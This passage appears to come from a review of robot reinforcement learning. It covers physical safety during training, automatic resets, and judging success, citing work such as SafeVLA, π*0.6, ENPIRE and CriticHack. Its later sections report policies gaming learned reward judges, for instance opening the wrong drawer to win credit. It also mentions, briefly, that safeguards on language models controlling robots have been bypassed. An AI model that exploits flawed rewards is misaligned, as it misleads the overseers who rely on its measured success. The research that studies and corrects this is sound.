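Other researchers have protected the robot physically. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a 56 cm, 3.4 kg humanoid from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. As the humanoid walked on a treadmill, the arm followed its horizontal movements and gradually lowered it so that it carried more of its own weight. If the humanoid leaned too far or pulled too hard on the ropes, the system stopped the attempt and the arm lifted it. A policy trained in simulation doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of practice. The humanoid also learned from scratch, in 15 minutes, to swing itself back and forth on the ropes.

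The arm's support affected what the robot learned. When the arm stayed high, the reward rose quickly but dropped sharply once the arm came down, because the policy had come to rely on the support. When the arm started low, the robot fell often and learned more slowly. Hu and colleagues had to design the lowering schedule by hand for this task. A full-sized humanoid would need an industrial arm or a crane.

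### Does a competent starting policy solve the problem?

A robot that starts with a pretrained policy doesn't have to begin with random movements, but it can still do a lot of damage. In the USB experiment, SERL learned from 50 successful demonstrations and still caused 56 unsafe events per run. Hu and colleagues note that four-legged robots are stable enough to begin real-world practice with a policy from simulation, whereas any initial weakness in a humanoid's policy could make it fall.

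VLAs have the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, tested them in simulated homes, where a mobile robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. They counted safety violations, which included repeated collisions in tight corners, hitting things that had moved out of view, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down a knife balanced on the edge of a table, and touching a hot stove.

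In the task that combined finding and picking up, a policy trained by imitation succeeded 14% of the time, with an average cost of 14 per episode. An existing RL method that optimized only task success reached 60.5%, but its cost was 43, so the robot was more dangerous on this measure. Zhang and colleagues then used constrained RL, with the limit set at 20% of that method's cost, and reached 63.7% success with a cost of 8. Across all three tasks, total cost fell by 84% and average success rose from 78% to 81%. The self-adjusting weight also achieved a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

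Training took 15 to 25 million steps per task, all in simulation, where collisions don't break anything. *SafeVLA* therefore mainly provides evidence about the safety of the finished policy, and little about how to learn safely on a real robot. The one physical test was a pick-up task, for which the paper provides videos but no success rate.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) object in *ShieldVLA* that a limit on expected cost still allows occasional critical violations. Their method estimates how bad the worst moment ahead will be if the robot acts as safely as it can. Training pursues only the reward when a safe way forward seems to exist, and only a return to safety otherwise. In five simulated tasks, costs were between 21% and 74% lower than with SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57%, although the simple average of the five is about 47%. In the task that combined finding and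 picking up, the robot still completed only 49% of episodes without a violation. *VLSA* (2025) makes a similar criticism of RL-trained safety and returns to restricting actions by adding a layer that enforces explicit limits while the policy runs.

### Harmful instructions

The grasping and walking policies in the 2021 paper took no spoken or written instructions, so nobody could ask them to do something harmful. A user can ask a vision-language-action model (VLA) to do something harmful, or something that sounds harmless but is dangerous in context. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), researchers have already bypassed the safeguards of language models controlling commercial robots.

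More recent robot safety work also tests whether models recognise physical danger. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes tests that use images and scenarios drawn from real injury reports. Its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), combines rules against harmful content with reasoning about safety before acting, and keeps low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. The danger-recognition tests compare a model's answers with human judgements, so a good score shows that the model can identify a hazard, but not that a robot running it will avoid one. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces a newer version of these tests and reports gaps that developers would have to close before such systems could meet industrial safety standards, including a difference in performance between text and other kinds of input.

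## Resetting the scene and scoring each attempt

A simulator puts everything back in place after each attempt and can determine from its own data whether the robot succeeded. With a real robot, someone or something has to do both jobs, often thousands of times. Ibarz and colleagues divide robot persistence, the last of their twelve challenges, into two parts. Self persistence means the robot avoids damage and keeps its full range of motion, which is the purpose of the safety methods above. Task persistence means the robot can keep retrying the task.

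### Which tasks a robot can repeat by itself

QT-Opt's robots could make hundreds of thousands of grasps largely because they worked over a bin. Its raised walls kept most objects within reach. To reset the scene, an arm only had to open its gripper above the bin and return to its home position.

Minitaur's practice area was 5 metres long, and a person had to carry the robot back whenever it reached the end. In a 2017 experiment, another robot learned to shoot a hockey puck, and a person put the puck back in front of the stick after each shot. Ibarz and colleagues report that both experiments stopped when the people doing the resets began to feel back pain. The experiments yielded only a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials.

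Some tasks are hard to repeat because objects can end up out of the robot's reach. The robot then has to learn, from very little data, to avoid the actions that put them there. Recognising the problem is also difficult from camera images alone, which may not clearly show that a block has fallen out of the bin.

In other tasks, undoing the work is as hard as doing it. A robot that has screwed a cap onto a bottle has to unscrew it before it can practise again. Pouring and assembly can take many steps to reverse. Welding, cutting food and writing with a marker can't be reversed, so another robot might have to fetch new materials, which could be much harder than the task itself.

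### Learning to undo the task

A robot can also learn to reset the scene. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns reward for returning the robot and its surroundings to the starting state.

The reset policy's Q-function also limits what the forward policy may do. The forward policy can take an action only if

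$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this Q-value is roughly the probability that a reset will succeed. Suppose the robot is pushing a puck towards the edge of a table. When the next push would make a successful reset too unlikely, the software blocks it and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the forward policy can explore further. A person steps in only after a set number of failed resets.

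In a simulated puck-pushing task, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another, where a robot ran along a clifftop, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. Resets also mattered when no mistake was irreversible. In a task of swinging a ball into a cup, a learner with no reset policy kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, so it never learned to catch the ball from below.

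All of these experiments were simulated, so the software could measure exactly how far the scene was from its starting state. A real robot has to estimate this from noisy sensors. As with learning to predict falls, the method needs some failures first, and it treats a broken wine glass as no worse than a block pushed out of reach. Ibarz and colleagues say the approach suits tasks with a single starting point that the robot can reach from most other states. Driving is a poor fit, for example, because a self-driving car can't safely reverse all the way back to where it set off.

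Later researchers found ways to relax that condition. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes several, including work by Gupta and colleagues that chains tasks so that the end of one is the start of another. For example, a robot could practise putting a cup on a shelf and then taking it down. In *RADAR* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, plans a reset that undoes the steps of the original task in reverse order. If the reverse plan fails, the scene stays as the robot left it.

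### What goes wrong when nobody is watching

Unattended robots can collect bad data for a long time before anyone notices. Ibarz and colleagues found that their laboratory's ceiling lights switched off for part of the night, which made the images very dark. They recommend spot checks and early training runs on new data. Running around the clock still helps, because a policy trained in varied light copes better with changes in lighting.

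The robot also changes as its parts wear. The best policy from the grasping system that preceded QT-Opt lost 5% of its performance after as few as 800 grasps on one robot, because the gripper's fingers had worn. In extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks. If engineers test one policy on Monday and another on Friday, the second may look worse only because the fingers are more worn. Ibarz, Levine and colleagues recommend A/B testing, and alternating between the two policies would expose both to the same wear.

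### Turning a task into a number

In most of their case studies, Ibarz and colleagues avoided the general problem of judging success. They sometimes added sensors, such as an inertial sensor to measure the angle of a door and its handle, or motion capture to measure Minitaur's speed. For QT-Opt, the software only had to check the position of the gripper's fingers and compare camera images with and without the grasped object. For visual foresight, a person supplied a picture of the goal, but only when it was time to perform the task.

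None of these methods works for every task. The position of the fingers doesn't show whether a shirt is neatly folded, and a picture of the goal can't show whether a screw is tight.

Engineers can also guide the robot towards success by giving partial credit, which is called reward shaping. Rewarding the robot for being close to a door handle is an obvious choice for teaching it to open the door, but it can discourage the robot from backing away to try again when the gripper arrives at an angle from which it can't turn the handle. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point per step for each centimetre between gripper and handle, and opening the door earns 50 points. Backing off by 10 centimetres for ten steps loses 100 points, so the robot scores higher by staying at the handle and never opening the door. A smaller penalty would fix this case, but someone has to find the right size for every task.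 The software also has to locate the handle, which is easy in simulation and often difficult with only a camera.

The alternative is to learn the reward function from demonstrations, human annotations of attempts, or people's preferences between attempts. Ibarz and colleagues warned that learning it from demonstrations, known as inverse RL, is underspecified because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. If a person always opens the top drawer of a cabinet, the demonstrations fit a reward for opening the top drawer, opening any drawer, or pulling the nearest handle. A robot can also exploit errors in a learned reward, even when the reward function is continually updated on the robot's latest attempts. The researchers concluded that learning rewards in general, with minimal human supervision, was "an unsolved problem", and called task persistence "mostly an open problem".

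### π*0.6: people judge, a network fills in the details

Four years later, Levine and Finn were among the authors of a system that left both jobs largely to people. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, trained a VLA to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software turns that label into a reward for every step:

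$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 100. An attempt that succeeds on its fifth step scores −1 four times and then 0, for a total of −4. Succeeding on the tenth step would total −9, and failing on the fifth would total −104, so the robot gains by working faster but loses far more by failing. The formula has no task-specific terms, so it can be used for almost any task that a person can judge.

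To find out which movements helped, the system uses a value function, a second network that receives the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, its estimate is roughly minus the number of steps left. The software then calculates the advantage of an action, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

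For example, if the predicted value is −40 now and −25 ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten. If it instead drops a sleeve and the value falls to −45, the advantage is −15.

The method, RECAP, turns this number into a text label in the policy's input, "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold set for the task and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The policy trains on both good and bad actions and learns how they differ. Corrections by human operators always count as positive during training. When the robot performs the task, the label is set to positive so that the policy produces the better kind of action. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of applying standard RL algorithms to a large VLA, and a policy trained this way folded more laundry per hour than policies trained with two alternative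 methods on the same data.

In the clearest test, the robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly got slower at first, and its throughput doubled only after a second round of data collection.

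These results are strong evidence that a simple reward can improve complicated skills, but they don't contradict either of the 2021 paper's conclusions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still supplied the labels, interventions and resets. Learning While Deploying also relied on human intervention. *ALOE* (2026), which trains VLAs with a different kind of value estimate, still needs human supervision and names automated resets as the next step.

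Interventions may be the easiest of these jobs to reduce. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a critic detects when an attempt has stopped making progress and picks a promising state from a memory of past interventions. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state. Across five real tasks, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, while average success rose from 81% to 88%. Much of the human effort came earlier, because the memory has to be built from past interventions.

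### Using predicted progress as the judge

The success label can come from a network too. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a model on demonstrations to predict how many steps remain until a goal is complete. If $d(o,g)$ is that prediction for an image $o$ and a goal $g$, the reward for a step is

$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g)$$

If the prediction falls from 30 steps to 28, the robot earns 2 points. If the robot then drops the object and the prediction rises to 50, it loses 22 points. The attempt counts as a success when the prediction gets close to zero. Scoring attempts this way could avoid the door-handle problem, because backing away would count as progress if the demonstrations showed people backing away to get a better grip.

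In the main real-world test, three or four robots learned to push coloured blocks to places named in an instruction. Their success rate rose from about 62% to about 88% in roughly 20 hours, with about 3% more data. One person watched all the robots, put back blocks that fell off the table, and shuffled the blocks at any station where they had not been shuffled for five minutes. In another test, two robots learned to push a plastic banana, which was not in the robot demonstrations, and their success rate rose from about 63% to 85% in eight hours.

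But a model that scores attempts from camera images can't score what the cameras don't show. In a simulated task, the images didn't show whether a peg had reached the end of its socket, so the researchers added a bonus based on the simulator's records. The model also has trouble scoring serious failures, because demonstrations contain few of them. Success rates could also fall when training continued past its best point. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest the policy was over-optimising the reward, much as the 2021 paper had warned.

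### Coding agents that write the resets and the checks

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write both the reset routines and the success checks. People provide a few minutes of video showing successes and failures, and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. An agent then writes a program and tests it against labelled examples. The check for a fastened zip tie uses two camera views to determine whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view can be misleading. The check for inserting a pin combines the camera image with the gripper's height and the force on it.

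The resets combine tools for finding objects, gripping them and planning a path. To practise fitting a graphics card, for instance, the robot locates the card's slot, grips the card, pulls it out and carries it to a waiting position. Many resets put the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as holding a pin just above its hole, so it spends its time on the movements it most needs to practise. Once people have approved the resets and checks, agents run the experiments and rewrite the training code without further human help. Using eight robots, the agents reached a near-perfect success rate on pin insertion in about 40 minutes.

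The headline success rate of 99% allows eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% within eight attempts. Xiao and colleagues reply that the attempts aren't independent, because the robot responds to its last failure, and that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. That is reasonable, but the 99% isn't comparable with the 97% for folding the T-shirt. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, all three coding agents succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

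ENPIRE is the best evidence here that the 2021 paper's view of resets is now too pessimistic for known objects at a fixed workstation. People still have to help set up each new task, and irreversible tasks still use up materials. For example, one of ENPIRE's tasks is cutting the tail off a zip tie, and someone or something has to replace the tie after every success.

### How policies exploit automatic judges

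General-purpose judges make mistakes that people would easily spot. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about robots. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. According to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), rewording the instruction can make such models give contradictory scores to the same attempt.

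Training can make these errors more common, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training, but the robot never learned to complete the task.

That failure is easy to find by checking the success rate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that such a check misses. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a network that judges attempts from video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer, and failed to open the right one, 10.9 points more often. When they used the simulator's own record of success instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. They then ran the policies on a real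 robot arm:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer had looked accurate before training. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

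A formula with the same form as the one behind Learning While Deploying explains why successes and wrong drawers both increased. Here it applies to outcomes instead of single actions. It multiplies each outcome's starting share by $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, and the judge gives them average scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong drawers both grow as the other failures shrink, so an engineer who looks only at the success rate sees an improvement and misses the increase in wrong drawers.

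Before training a robot to stack blocks, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three block arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong block more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

To fix this, they score each attempt on new images in which every object the instruction doesn't mention is back where it started. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit, and the extra failures almost disappeared. They trained in simulation, where software can easily produce such images. A robot that learns entirely in the real world would need another way to make them. The 2021 paper's conclusion that general rewards are an unsolved problem therefore still holds, although automatic checks now work for some specific tasks.
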